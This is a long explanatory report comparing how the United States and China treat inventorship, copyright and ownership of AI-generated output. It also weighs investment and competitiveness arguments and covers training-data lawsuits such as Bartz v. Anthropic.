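China's patent office, CNIPA, also separates AI-assisted inventions from AI-generated ones. In its answers about its trial guidelines of December 2024, CNIPA bases the distinction on whether a natural person made a substantial contribution. An AI system cannot be the inventor of either kind, because it cannot hold rights under the Civil Code. SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law foundation, notes in its summary of the draft guidelines that applicants have nobody to name as the inventor of an AI-generated invention.

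CNIPA has since written the natural-person rule into its main examination guidelines. Thaler is contesting the rule in China as well. According to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, CNIPA rejected his DABUS application and upheld the rejection on review, and his challenge is pending before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court.

The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026 left copyright in AI outputs open but set a rule for patents. Under the Opinions, An Ranran reports, judges should treat an AI-related invention as eligible for a patent if it solves a technical problem by technical means that follow the laws of nature. They should refuse protection if the invention is illegal, immoral or harmful to the public interest, or if no natural person made a substantial contribution. A person who used AI is the inventor if she made a creative contribution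 to the invention's "substantive features", broadly those that set it apart from what people already knew. China's patent regulations have long excluded people who only organised the work, supplied the equipment or did supporting tasks.

The Opinions apply the ordinary disclosure standard to AI-related inventions, so an applicant probably has to explain how to make the invention but not how a model arrived at it.

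On paper, the Chinese test is easier to meet than the American one. In the United States, a person working alone with AI must have conceived the complete invention, while in China a creative contribution to the features that matter is enough. The American test is somewhat flexible because inventors may use ideas from other sources, so the two tests could give the same result in most cases.

Chinese policy may still change. In July 2026 Rui Wenbiao, a deputy head of CNIPA, said the office would study whether AI-generated material can be patented and who could apply, and would revise its AI guidelines when the time was right, according to China News Service (2026). Less than six weeks later the court excluded inventions with no substantial human contribution, but its Opinions do not stop legislators from changing the law.

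The Chinese scholars Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025) argue in *AIGC對發明人認定標準的挑戰與應對* (roughly, "AI-generated content and the test for inventorship") that the present test leaves AI-generated inventions with no human inventor. As a compromise, they would lower the contribution a person has to make, so that more people count as inventors. They would also raise the level of skill that patent law assumes an ordinary practitioner has, which would deny patents to inventions that any competent practitioner with a good model could have produced.

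### A chemist, an engineer and an algorithm

The table applies both tests to three cases. It is a forecast, since neither country's courts have decided cases like these.

| How the invention came about | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist picks one of a model's suggested molecules | Doubtful if she only picks; probably a patent if she alters the molecule or works out how to make it | Doubtful if she takes the top suggestion; better if her own expertise drove the choice |
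| An engineer sets the problem and tests the results | Weak, unless his instructions already contained the key to the solution | Weak, unless something he specified is among the substantive features |
| A system finds the result with no human input | No patent | No patent |

The chemist has a better claim than someone who picks a picture from a batch, a choice the US Copyright Office does not protect. American courts have held that conceiving a new compound requires knowing both its structure and a workable way to make it, so she supplies part of the conception if she devises the synthesis. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, they also accept that an inventor sometimes has no complete idea until an experiment succeeds.

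In a 2020 cancer-treatment case, the Federal Circuit found that a researcher named Freeman was a joint inventor of a treatment he had not thought of. He qualified because he had used an automated search of a sequence database and then run experiments showing that several kinds of tumour carried a certain protein. But he was working with other people, and a judge might be less generous to a chemist who had worked only with a model. In China, the chemist would have to explain why choosing the molecule was creative when the model had supplied its structure, which is what makes a compound new.

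Suppose the engineer asks a model for a lighter cooling plate, builds the ten designs it returns and finds that one works. His request only states a goal, and the AZT case suggests that testing the designs adds little to his claim to be the inventor. If he had told the model to route the coolant through branching channels of a certain width, and the patent claims those channels, he would have a good argument in both countries that he is the inventor. As models become able to do more from vague requests, fewer engineers will write such specific instructions.

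In October 2026 Anthropic published "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", and it reports that an internal version of Claude, its AI model, found the core algorithm with no human input. Under both countries' rules, that algorithm has no inventor. The paper gives a faster method for a famous logic problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Together with a separate OpenAI result that month, it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that no method this fast exists.

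It would also fail because American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical methods, and Chinese law requires technical means that follow the laws of nature. A human mathematician who had found the same algorithm could not have patented it either. But engineers already use programs that solve this kind of logic problem to check chip designs, and one who turned the new method into a better checking tool might be able to patent the tool, though the core algorithm would stay free for everyone. Anthropic's publication also prevents anyone from later patenting the algorithm as new.

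### What falls outside, and whether anyone will admit it

The share of inventions with no human inventor will probably grow as AI systems do more alone, but nobody knows how large it is. When the USPTO asked for comments in 2023, the American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that people still made the core inventive decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, replied that AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a person only gave it a problem. The 3-SAT algorithm suggests that FICPI was right about the technology's direction, but one result in mathematics doesn't show how often this happens in drug laboratories.

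There seems to be no official count of patents that disclose AI use. Published figures on "AI patents" generally cover inventions that contain AI, such as a new way to train a model, rather than ordinary inventions made with its help. The US rules do not produce this data either. The 2024 guidance told applicants that they would rarely need to submit information about inventorship, and the 2025 version keeps the presumption that the people they name are the true inventors. Wei, Jiang and Meng (2024) of the law firm Han Kun explain that Chinese examiners deciding whether an invention is a kind that can be patented usually do not look into where it came from. At that step, they would usually treat an antenna that AI helped design the same as one that a person designed alone.

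Applicants therefore have good reason to overstate the human contribution. The USPTO rejects every claim in an application that names an AI system as inventor, but it usually raises no questions when the application names an employee. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what people contributed and to avoid naming AI systems in their filings. This advice is legally sound and compatible with honesty, but a company that follows it will have records of human contributions and a patent that never mentions the model. In China, local patent subsidies have given applicants another reason to file.

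American rules limit how far an applicant can go in crediting a person with an AI system's work. Every inventor named in an application must sign an oath that she believes she is an original inventor, and applicants must disclose evidence against their own claim. The USPTO said in 2024 that this could include evidence that an AI system made the contribution credited to a person. Litigation is probably the bigger deterrent. A company sued for infringement can argue that nobody named on the patent invented anything, and an American court can order the owner to hand over its prompts and logs. The same kind of record that helps a Chinese artist prove she made her picture could help a generic drug maker show that a chemist did not invent her molecule. Drug patents face this risk more than most because generic manufacturers routinely challenge the valuable ones. A company may not learn that its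 patent is worthless until it has paid for the clinical trials.

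## The case for protecting AI outputs to attract investment

Some judges, companies and scholars think a government can bring money into AI by letting people own what it makes. Their argument has four steps:

1. Buyers pay more for a picture, song or program if competitors cannot copy it.
2. Creators therefore earn more from AI outputs and use AI more.
3. AI developers earn more from these creators and spend more on improving their models.
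4. The country that protects AI outputs first gains investment at the expense of countries that do not.

Few people make the whole argument that protecting AI outputs attracts investment. Chinese judges and officials mostly talk about encouraging people to use AI, while the claim that business will move between countries comes largely from a few American commenters.

### How copyright might lead to better models

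An advertiser who commissions a picture usually wants to be the only company using it. A designer can sell that exclusivity only if she owns the picture; otherwise, she can charge only for her time. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub similarly told the U.S. Copyright Office that works made with AI tools lose commercial value if creators cannot count on protection, and that fewer people will then adopt the tools.

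Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, cite evidence that prices for AI art on freelancing platforms fell after an American court ruled against copyright in it. They also model the argument mathematically. A regulator decides how much AI companies must pay to train on people's work and how strongly the law protects AI content compared with human work. The most skilled creators make content themselves, those in the middle use an AI tool, and the least skilled make nothing. One AI company sells the tool and decides how much human-made content to buy to improve it. Stronger protection lets creators keep more of the value of AI content, so more of them use the tool and the company has more reason to improve it.

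The model supports the investment argument when there is plenty of existing material to train on, which Yang and Zhang think is still true of video. When material is scarce, as they think it is for text, stronger protection increases demand for the AI tool but also draws people away from making the human content that the company needs for training. In that case, letting the company train on that content for free helps AI development if the law protects outputs weakly and holds it back if the law protects them strongly.

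China may adopt both fair use for training data and better protection for AI outputs, since its new plans favour them. If Yang and Zhang are right, generous versions of both could slow AI development in fields that are short of human-made data.

Yang and Zhang also assume some of what supporters need to prove. In their model, competition makes the AI company pass on whatever it earns through a better or cheaper tool, so the link between higher earnings and better models is an assumption. They further assume that only human content improves models, though they say their main results hold as long as human content is more useful than AI content. Developers now train on a good deal of AI content, which may weaken that assumption.

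The model also leaves out much of what AI companies sell. A firm that uses AI to answer customers' emails or fix its own software benefits whether or not it can stop others from copying the result. Copyright in outputs would increase demand mainly among people who sell pictures, music, text or code, and they may be a small part of the market.

### What Chinese judges have said

Zhu Ge, the judge who presided over Li v. Liu, defended the ruling at a public lecture in January 2024. She said the court wanted to encourage people to create with new tools, and that denying protection to all AI content "would deal a blow to the industry", according to the South China Morning Post's *Why a Chinese court's landmark decision recognising the copyright for an AI-generated image*. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that the court had considered the likely effect on AI companies and that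 she hoped the case would inform later legislation. She also said courts should keep deciding such cases one at a time.

In these reports Zhu talks about the use of AI and the industry's health. The word "investment" comes from Yang and Zhang, who write that the presiding judge in one of the Chinese cases argued in an interview that protection would encourage the use of AI and so drive investment. Zhu's own article, *"AI文生图"的法律属性与权利归属研究* (2024) (roughly, "The legal nature and ownership of AI text-to-image works"), gives a more lawyerly account. According to its abstract, the court weighed the interests of the two parties, the groups they belonged to and the public, as well as the legislature's choices. The abstract does not mention competition with other countries.

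Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, co-author of the model and critic of the ruling, argued in The Strategist's *China's short-sighted AI regulation* (2023) that the ruling was part of a wider Chinese effort to overtake the United States in AI. The US government was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government had told regulators and courts to be cautious and tolerant towards AI. In her view, copyright in AI content strengthens the incentive to use AI and makes AI products more valuable.

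She also offered a separate reason for protection. If the law refuses copyright to AI pictures, artists may be tempted to pass them off as their own work, which would make it harder for developers to identify the human-made material their models need. Even so, she expected China's approach to bring a surge of lawsuits and discourage human creativity in the long run.

Other Chinese judges disagree with Zhu Ge. MLex's *China tech-hub judge questions copyright for AI-generated content* (2025) reports that Zhu Jianjun, a senior intellectual property judge in Shenzhen, argued in a Supreme People's Court magazine against copyright for AI-generated content. Shenzhen is one of China's main technology centres, so a judge there has as much reason as anyone to care about the industry.

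### What the Chinese plans say

China's national planning documents treat intellectual property as a means of competing with other countries, but they do not promise ownership of AI outputs. The State Council's intellectual property plan for 2026–2030 calls intellectual property a strategic resource for national development and a core element of international competitiveness. The plan's goal is for China's overall strength in intellectual property to be among the best in the world by 2035. China IP News' *What You Need to Know About China's IP Blueprint for 2026–2030* (2026), an official summary, says that "wherever innovation advances, IP protection must keep pace."

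This fits the investment argument, but the plan's call for better protection rules for AI outputs is much vaguer. The plan also calls for a project in which intellectual property and AI strengthen each other. It does not say whether anyone should own an output produced only by prompting.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, the country's overall economic plan for the same period, is more cautious still, asking officials only to explore rules on who owns AI outputs. The same passage covers the duties of developers, operators and users, and follows a call for better AI laws and ethical guidelines. The planners may therefore be as interested in assigning responsibility for harmful outputs as in deciding who profits from valuable ones.

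China's National Copyright Administration aims to have 9.5 million works registered a year by 2030, up about 27 percent from 7.49 million in 2025, according to Ehangzhou's *China unveils copyright plan for 2026-30* (2026). This target could push towards protection, because officials would reach it more easily if they accepted large numbers of AI-assisted works. However, registering a work does not guarantee that a court will protect it.

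The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 Opinions tell judges to help the AI industry grow and to keep strengthening protection for AI innovations, but the court left open whether copyright can protect AI outputs. If the court had thought such copyright was essential to the industry, it would have had a strong reason to settle the question.

Some Chinese scholars would go further than the planners. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft that Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote as a suggestion to legislators, would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect content that people make with AI's help. Protection would depend on how much the user contributed to the final content, so a person who typed a few words might get none.

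### The American version

In the United States, the argument about competition between countries appears most clearly in comments to the Copyright Office. One commenter, Dallas Joder, warned that the centre of cultural production would "shift to other nations with more AI-friendly policy environments". He also thought that refusing copyright would not help American artists, because cheap, unowned AI content from abroad would flood their market.

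The Intellectual Property Owners Association, which represents companies that hold patents and copyrights, made the more modest argument to the Office that uncertainty about works people create with AI tools makes it harder for companies to plan and invest. Clearer rules could address this concern without giving anyone more rights, and the Office believed its January 2025 report had already dealt with much of it.

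Ryan Abbott, a law professor who leads the Artificial Inventor Project and has represented Stephen Thaler, makes a broader case for owning machine-made works. Google and others told the Copyright Office that a machine needs no incentive to create, but Abbott has argued in his academic work that the people who build, own and use machines do respond to incentives. He told the Office that copyright exists mainly to benefit the public, so the law should protect works that the public values even if no human wrote them.

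Abbott also proposed that the law presume the owner of an AI system to be the author of its outputs. This would reward AI developers directly. But the company running an image generator would own every picture its customers made, unless its terms of service gave them the rights.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, treated intellectual property as a matter of national security. Its 2021 final report argued that China was using intellectual property policy as a tool of its technology strategy while the United States had no comparable policy for AI. The report focused mostly on patents, especially American court rulings that made some software and biotechnology inventions hard to patent. It listed inventions by AI systems among the questions for officials to study, but did not say that the United States should let people own them. People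 who want copyright in AI pictures can cite the report's general argument about competition, but it does not recommend such copyright.

### A shorter right made for AI outputs

Some supporters of protection prefer a sui generis right, meaning one created specifically for AI outputs, to ordinary copyright. ImageRights, a company that helps photographers enforce their copyrights, told the U.S. Copyright Office that lawmakers could design such a right around the mix of human and machine work. Another commenter suggested a shorter term and a clearer rule on who owns the output. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thought registration could be faster and cheaper, with less paperwork to show which parts came from AI.

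This kind of right would suit the investment argument better than copyright does. A right that required no human expression could cover the bulk output of stock-image companies, which neither country clearly protects now. A term of a few years might let them earn back what they spent.

Neighbouring rights in China's copyright law are already close to a model for protecting AI outputs. They are narrower than copyright and protect people such as performers, record producers and broadcasters without requiring originality. Wan and Li note that most Chinese scholars who oppose copyright in outputs generated from prompts alone still think a neighbouring right is possible. They add that US copyright law has no such category and that the United States would probably need a separate statute.

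Wan and Li themselves doubt that neighbouring rights suit AI outputs, because these rights reward people who bring existing works to the public, as a singer does with a song, and someone who prompts an image generator is not doing that. They also worry that a new right would encourage disputes that would not otherwise arise. For now they would rely on unfair competition law, which lets a court stop one business from unfairly exploiting another's product but does not give anyone a general right over each picture.

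The economic objection to protecting AI outputs is that there may be little spending to recover. Zhang, Fan and Guo (2025) observe in *Digital Alchemy* that generative AI has cut the cost of producing each additional piece of content to an unprecedented low. A right that helps someone recover the cost of a picture makes little sense if the picture cost a few cents. The case for protection is stronger when an output costs little to generate but a lot to test, as a drug candidate does.

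### Whether the country that protects first gains

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the country that protects AI outputs first will gain investment, because copyright depends on where copying happens, not on the maker's nationality. For example, suppose a company in Hangzhou and another in Ohio each sell $10 million of AI-generated pictures a year. China protects the pictures, the United States does not, and protection lets a seller charge a fifth more.

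If the Hangzhou company sells $9 million of its pictures in China, protection earns it an extra $1.8 million. If the Ohio company sells $500,000 of its pictures there, it earns an extra $100,000. Neither company would earn more from protection by moving if it kept the same customers. The Hangzhou company would still earn the extra $1.8 million if it moved to Ohio, and the Ohio company would still earn only an extra $100,000 if it moved to China. Patents work similarly, since an American company can get a Chinese patent on the same terms as a Chinese company.

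This undermines Joder's prediction that production will move abroad and weakens his point about the flood of foreign content. If Congress granted copyright in AI outputs, national treatment would require American courts to protect Chinese AI-generated pictures too. American artists would face just as many foreign pictures, and the sellers of those pictures would have stronger rights.

The Berne Convention has no rule on machine-made material, so China could claim that AI outputs are not works under the treaty and that it may therefore protect only those of its own citizens. But the Beijing court protected Li's picture as an ordinary work of fine art, under the same statute that protects foreign paintings. It would be hard for a Chinese court to call such a picture a work when a Chinese user made it and something else when an American did.

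The Berne Convention lets a country stop protecting a foreign work once its copyright at home has expired. A Chinese company that copied an American AI-generated picture could also argue that, if the picture has no American copyright, its term is zero. But the exception probably covers only copyrights that have expired, not works that never had one, because the convention makes protection in each country independent of protection at home. Chinese courts do not seem to have decided this question for an AI output.

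Supporters can reply that protecting AI outputs at home still helps local firms most, as in the example of the imaginary companies. Chinese companies usually sell more in China than American ones do. They also know the courts and do not face the restrictions that China places on foreign films and games. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so when Chinese creators use more AI, most of the money probably goes to Chinese developers.

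This is the best version of the argument, but it falls short of what supporters promise governments. It explains how protection could help firms that already sell mainly in China, but not how it could attract foreign firms. The money also doesn't always go to local developers. Li and Lin both made their pictures with Western models, though this may be less common now that Chinese models have improved a great deal. And protection can raise prices only if copiers fear the courts, which is doubtful when Chinese judges have awarded such small sums.

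A sui generis right could give a larger advantage to the country that protects AI outputs first. World trade rules on intellectual property require national treatment only for the neighbouring rights they provide for, so a government could probably reserve a new right in AI outputs for its own nationals and for companies based in its territory. Europe's database right and the American chip-layout law both protect foreigners only on certain conditions. If China created such a right, an American company might have a reason to open a Chinese subsidiary and produce its pictures there. The United States could respond by creating its own right and offering it to Chinese companies only if China did the same for Americans. If both governments agreed, the advantage of going first would disappear, and people in both countries would have to pay for pictures they could previously copy for free.

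## The case for leaving AI outputs free to copy

When nobody owns an AI output, anyone may copy it, sell it or build on it. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI, and about half dealt with ownership of outputs. Of those, the vast majority agreed that existing law was adequate and that copyright does not cover material a system makes entirely by itself.

Opponents of wider ownership of AI outputs argue that it would reward people for work they would do anyway, crowd out human artists with machine-made material, and stop businesses from reusing outputs for free. Angela Huyue Zhang, who criticised the Beijing ruling in Li v. Liu, adds that ownership could harm the AI industry it is meant to help.

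### Whose behaviour a new right would change

The US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in order to promote progress, so American lawyers tend to ask whether a right would produce anything that would not otherwise exist. *Initial Comments in Response to August 30, 2023 Notice of Inquiry* (Tang, Karanicolas and colleagues, 2023) considers each possible beneficiary of a right in AI outputs. The AI system needs no incentive. Its developers can already patent their machinery and hold copyright in their software. The user spends so little on each output that she can compete with copiers without a legal monopoly.

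A group of law professors including Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, agreed with Google about machines, writing that AIs do their work "without regard to incentives". Creative Commons, the nonprofit known for its free licences, argued in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* that copyright in code already gives developers enough incentive.

Tang and colleagues also cited AI's growth in 2023 without such rights. That year, Hollywood studios signed a contract requiring them to tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, so the studios evidently meant to keep using it. This is good evidence that developers can do without the rights, since they earn money from subscriptions and do not need to own what their customers make. It is weaker evidence about people who want to sell outputs, because nobody can count the businesses they might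 have started if they had the rights.

Supporters of ownership reply that testing AI output can cost much more than generating it. Suppose a publisher of workplace training has a model write twenty versions of a forklift safety lesson for a few dollars. It spends $50,000 testing them on warehouse workers and sells the version that leads to the fewest mistakes. A rival can then copy that version for free.

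Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues that the law should reward only what a person adds, such as edits or an arrangement. The U.S. Copyright Office already follows this rule. Elmahjub also thinks that customers and professional standards give people reason to refine their work.

This seems fair to an artist who retouches a picture, but the training publisher gets no protection because it changed nothing. If an employee had written the lesson, the publisher would own it and could recover the cost of the trials by selling it. Copyright does not reward testing itself, but it has long let publishers earn back what they spend on it. They lose that protection when a machine writes the text, though they can regain some of it by having a person rewrite and rearrange the version that did best in the trials.

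Some opponents of broad protection would let people own more of what AI makes as they gain more control over it. In *Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability*, Tianxiang He (2026) discusses a Chinese video tool that combines a user's own pictures according to her instructions. He thinks that if the tool follows those instructions faithfully, she resembles a film director, who can be an author without holding the camera.

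Samuelson's column *AI Authorship Revisited*, in Communications of the ACM, describes another version of the incentive argument, in which some people claim that users will not publish their outputs unless they own them. Li posted his picture on Xiaohongshu months before the Beijing court protected it, and Feng, who designed the butterfly chair, posted her prompts as well as her pictures. But a company then sold similar chairs and Feng lost in court, which might make the next designer less open.

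### Flooded markets and opportunistic lawsuits

Authors' groups worry most about the volume of AI output. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI material could "obliterate the markets for much human creation". The Authors Guild feared that middle-income creative professions would suffer badly.

Universal Music Group, the largest record company, estimated that there were 170 million AI-generated tracks and said they threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so every play of an AI-generated track leaves less for everyone else. But Universal has an interest in making the problem look large, and a track that nobody plays earns no share of the pool.

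These tracks appeared in large numbers while the Copyright Office was refusing to register machine-made work, so the supply does not depend on ownership. Uploading a song costs almost nothing, and a platform can pay the uploader whether or not anyone holds a copyright.

Ownership could still make the flood of AI material worse, because people who can charge more for it will produce more of it. It would also give them access to songwriting royalties. American streaming services pay songwriters through the Mechanical Licensing Collective, and the Copyright Office told it in 2023 that songs without a human author do not qualify. Some people tried to collect anyway, and in September 2024 federal prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with a streaming fraud that relied on AI. If machine-made songs could have copyright, their makers could lawfully claim from the same pool as human songwriters,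 provided the listeners were real.

Refusing ownership of AI outputs protects some human creators more than others. A film studio that wants to stop rivals from using its characters has a reason to pay people to create them. A blogger who needs a picture for an article probably doesn't care about owning it and would rather use a free one than license one.

Opponents also expect opportunists to exploit ownership. Tianxiang He argues that authorities have no effective way to tell creative users from people seeking an unearned monopoly. Someone could generate thousands of pictures, search the web for similar ones and demand payment. Copyright does not stop a person who came up with a similar picture independently, but many people would rather pay than prove in court that they had done so. The temptation would be greater in the United States, where an owner who registers in time can usually claim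 at least $750 for each work copied, about ten times what Li received.

Refusing ownership of AI outputs mostly restrains people who tell the truth about using AI, because dishonest people can still claim ownership. Samuelson notes that registration officials generally cannot tell whether a machine made a picture, and that Stephen Thaler could easily have registered his if he had not said a machine made it. A defendant who can show how the picture was made may still defeat a dishonest claim.

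### Whether free outputs help a whole country

Tang and colleagues argue that unowned outputs add to a stock of works "available for all to build upon". They are writing about culture, but the same reasoning could apply to industrial policy. If an American firm uses AI to translate a repair manual or write useful code and then publishes the result, every other American firm can use it without asking or paying. Good tools and methods might spread faster than if each firm had to buy a licence or make its own.

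Research on older works suggests that copyright slows reuse. Yang and Zhang cite a study by the economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser of a wartime programme in which the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books. Scientists then built on those books more often, so in this case a government helped its own researchers by weakening ownership. The finding may apply less to AI outputs, because many of them are much easier to replace than a science book.

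Because people can generate their own pictures so cheaply, the case for free copying is weaker, as is the case for ownership. Tianxiang He reports that some scholars see little harm in owning AI pictures, because anyone who likes one can "roll their own". If so, the freedom to copy the picture is also worth little, since it saves the copier only a few cents.

Free copying saves much more when an output was expensive to test. If a hundred firms would each have spent $50,000 on their own trials of forklift lessons, copying the first firm's lesson could save the others nearly $5 million in total. But the first firm might never have run its trials if it had expected the others to copy.

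The effect of free copying therefore depends largely on why the first firm did the work. A warehouse company that tests lessons for its own staff will do so whether or not it owns the result, so copying by other firms is a pure gain. Most business use of AI is probably of this kind, but companies often keep such material to themselves, and a rule against ownership doesn't make them publish it. Free copying will probably bring the largest gains for material that firms publish anyway, such as manuals, websites and open-source code.

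If China protects AI outputs and the United States does not, American and Chinese firms could both copy freely in the United States and hold rights in China, where national treatment would extend protection to American firms. American firms would benefit most from free copying in the United States only because they do more of their business there, just as Chinese firms would benefit most from protection in China.

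### Zhang's warning about the Beijing ruling

Zhang, who was then at the University of Hong Kong, told Semafor soon after the ruling in Li v. Liu that it suggested a "pro-growth, business-friendly stance" on AI. The lawyer Qiao Wanli also expected the industry to gain, telling the South China Morning Post, "There's a trillion-dollar AI industry behind that 500-yuan ruling." In a December 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Zhang argued that Chinese authorities were so focused on leading in AI that they were overlooking the downsides.

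She acknowledged that the Beijing Internet Court ranks fairly low and that other Chinese courts do not have to follow its rulings. But she thought that such decisions in China "both reflect and shape policy", so the ruling mattered beyond the case.

She expected that owners of similar AI pictures would first sue one another. Courts would also have to decide whether these owners could charge developers for training on their pictures, so a right meant to help AI companies could leave them with more people to pay. Chinese law allows free use of copyrighted work only in narrow cases, and she predicted that courts would loosen those limits to spare developers these payments. Human creators would then have their work used without payment and compete with large amounts of AI material. She thought this could discourage them from creating and might lead to large job losses and public discontent.

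Zhang does not explicitly say in the essay how this would eventually hurt AI companies, but notes that models rely heavily on good human-made material, so developers would suffer if people made less of it.

Her prediction about training looks sound so far, since China's copyright regulator has proposed a fair-use system for training data, though the country's highest court has left the issue open. There is less evidence of the surge of lawsuits. Elmahjub and Tianxiang He were still discussing the same few Chinese rulings about two years later, although privately settled disputes would not appear in their work. The ruling has also shaped policy less than she expected. A court in Changshu followed it, but the Beijing court that issued it later rejected a claim for lack of proof.

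Zhang worried that artists would pass off AI pictures as their own. China has since required labels on AI-generated content on social media, which addresses that worry whether or not anyone owns the pictures.

None of this shows whether wide ownership would hurt China's AI industry, because Chinese courts have not granted it widely. Zhang's later model with S. Alex Yang supports her fears only where developers train for free and new human-made material is scarce. Stronger protection then leads to worse models. If unused material is plentiful and AI models are already good, free training combined with full protection is best for creators and society in the model, which would make the Chinese policy she criticised the right one.

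In Yang and Zhang's model, a government should protect AI outputs as little as possible if training is free, human-made data is scarce and it mainly wants better AI. This is close to current American copyright policy, if courts treat most training as fair use. Yang cautions in London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright* that where AI companies face little competition, protecting outputs may mostly benefit the dominant firms, at the expense of consumers and possibly of progress in the models.

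### Why the Copyright Office rejected new rights

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that no one had made the case for additional copyright or a sui generis right in AI-generated material. It ruled out copyright because, in its view, the Constitution allows copyright only for human authors. It accepted that Congress could consider a separate right but found the policy arguments for one unpersuasive.

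The Office doubted that the industry needed more encouragement, since AI developers already had patents, copyright in their software, trade secrets, access to investment and the advantage of reaching the market first. More incentives might even do harm, because if AI material drowned out human work, authors would earn less and probably produce less, and the public would find it harder to discover anything worthwhile. The Office added that training on AI outputs reportedly makes models worse, an argument that has since weakened.

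Some commenters said that protecting AI outputs would help people with disabilities create. The Copyright Office supported that aim but noted that the commenters' examples, such as text-to-speech, used AI as a tool and so did not put copyright at risk. It also doubted that a new statute would make the law much clearer, because officials and judges would still have to examine how each work was made.

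A few commenters feared foreign competition. The Copyright Office replied that "the United States is bound by our own Constitution and copyright principles", and it wanted the government to persuade other countries that a human-centred approach is good policy. Tianxiang He, drawing on the legal scholar Peter Yu, similarly expects countries to copy whichever of them finds the best solution. That would let the United States compete without matching the rights China grants.

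BigBear.ai, an AI company, told the Copyright Office that the Constitution does not forbid protecting AI-generated material, and the appeals court in Thaler v. Perlmutter did not decide that question. Even if the Office is right about copyright, Congress could create a separate right for AI outputs, as it did for chip layouts. The constitutional argument therefore does not settle whether a new right would help the United States compete. On that question, the Office relied on its doubts about incentives and on the fact that American law did not yet differ clearly from the law elsewhere.

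## The case that training data and computing power matter more

Some people, unlike both sides of the ownership debate, think ownership of AI outputs matters little to the contest between the United States and China, because the companies that build AI models do not make their money by owning outputs. Hugging Face told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" came from the hope of owning what models produce. People who hold this view pay more attention to what goes into a model, mainly data and computing power. Some of them think lawsuits over training data threaten American companies far more than the lack of ownership of AI-generated pictures does.

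### What AI companies sell

AI companies usually charge for access to their models, through monthly subscriptions for individuals or fees based on how much text a business's software sends to the model and gets back. The price is the same whether or not anyone can own the output. OpenAI's terms of use give customers whatever rights the company has in the outputs, which suggests that it does not expect to earn much from those rights.

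An AI company's income depends on how good its model is, what it charges, and how many customers its computers can serve. Better data and more chips improve the model, and more chips also let the company serve more people. Ownership of outputs adds to income only if it leads some customers to spend more. If a tenth of a company's sales go to people who resell pictures, music or text, and ownership would lead them to spend a fifth more, total sales would rise by 2 percent. A rival with a better model could easily take away more than that.

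Some developers give away their models. Jernite and colleagues count 15 organisations in China that have published a model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States. These developers presumably hope to earn money from cloud services or from the attention the models attract, neither of which requires exclusive rights in outputs.

Hugging Face was describing its own experience and had no survey to cite. It also benefits from free copying because it hosts freely shared models. But the way AI companies charge their customers supports its claim, at least for companies that build models.

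### The threat Hwang and Levine see

*In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (Hwang and Levine, 2025) makes the best-known argument about training. Tim Hwang, a lawyer at the publishing platform Substack, and Joshua Levine, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that AI development needs talent, computing power and data. The United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, they write, but copyright lawsuits would waste that lead if they cut developers off from data.

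They counted more than 40 lawsuits against American AI developers in June 2025 and called them an "existential threat". American law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. A training set can contain millions of works, so a developer that lost could owe more than it is worth. The think tank's earlier paper, *Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition* (2025), adds that some plaintiffs want courts to order developers to destroy data sets and retrain models.

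Hwang and Levine do not think licences would solve the problem. Nobody can easily measure how much each book or article contributes to a model, creators are unlikely to agree on one price, and no central body exists to collect the money. They want the courts, or failing that Congress, to confirm that developers may train on publicly available material.

Hwang and Levine think China is moving the other way. Chinese officials are setting up exchanges for trading data, and several city governments collect public data for developers to use. China's 2023 rules require companies that offer AI to the public to respect intellectual property, but exempt models for research and industry. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed that it had trained a model on text from Anna's Archive, a collection that includes pirated books. Hwang and Levine conclude that the Chinese authorities care more about the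 content models produce than about copyright in training data.

The DeepSeek example shows less than they suggest, because Anthropic and Meta also downloaded books from pirate sites. The difference is that American authors sued, and Anthropic agreed to a large settlement.

Unlike a rule on outputs, a rule on training can affect where companies work. A seller of AI-generated pictures has the same rights in China whether it is based in Ohio or Hangzhou. But training means making copies in a particular place, so a developer can choose which country's law applies by moving its computers. Hwang and Levine name Japan, Singapore and Israel as countries that already allow such training. But moving would be slow and expensive, and no major American developer seems to have left because of copyright.

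### American courts and the Justice Department

American judges weigh four things to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the kind of work copied, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

Two federal trial judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) summarise both cases in *Market Design for AI*. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use but that downloading books from pirate sites was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled for Meta, which had also used pirated books. He stressed that the writers who sued had built a poor record and might have won with a better one.

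Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Mills calls this a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material, but the settled claims concerned the pirated copies, so a developer that buys its books would not necessarily have to pay a similar amount.

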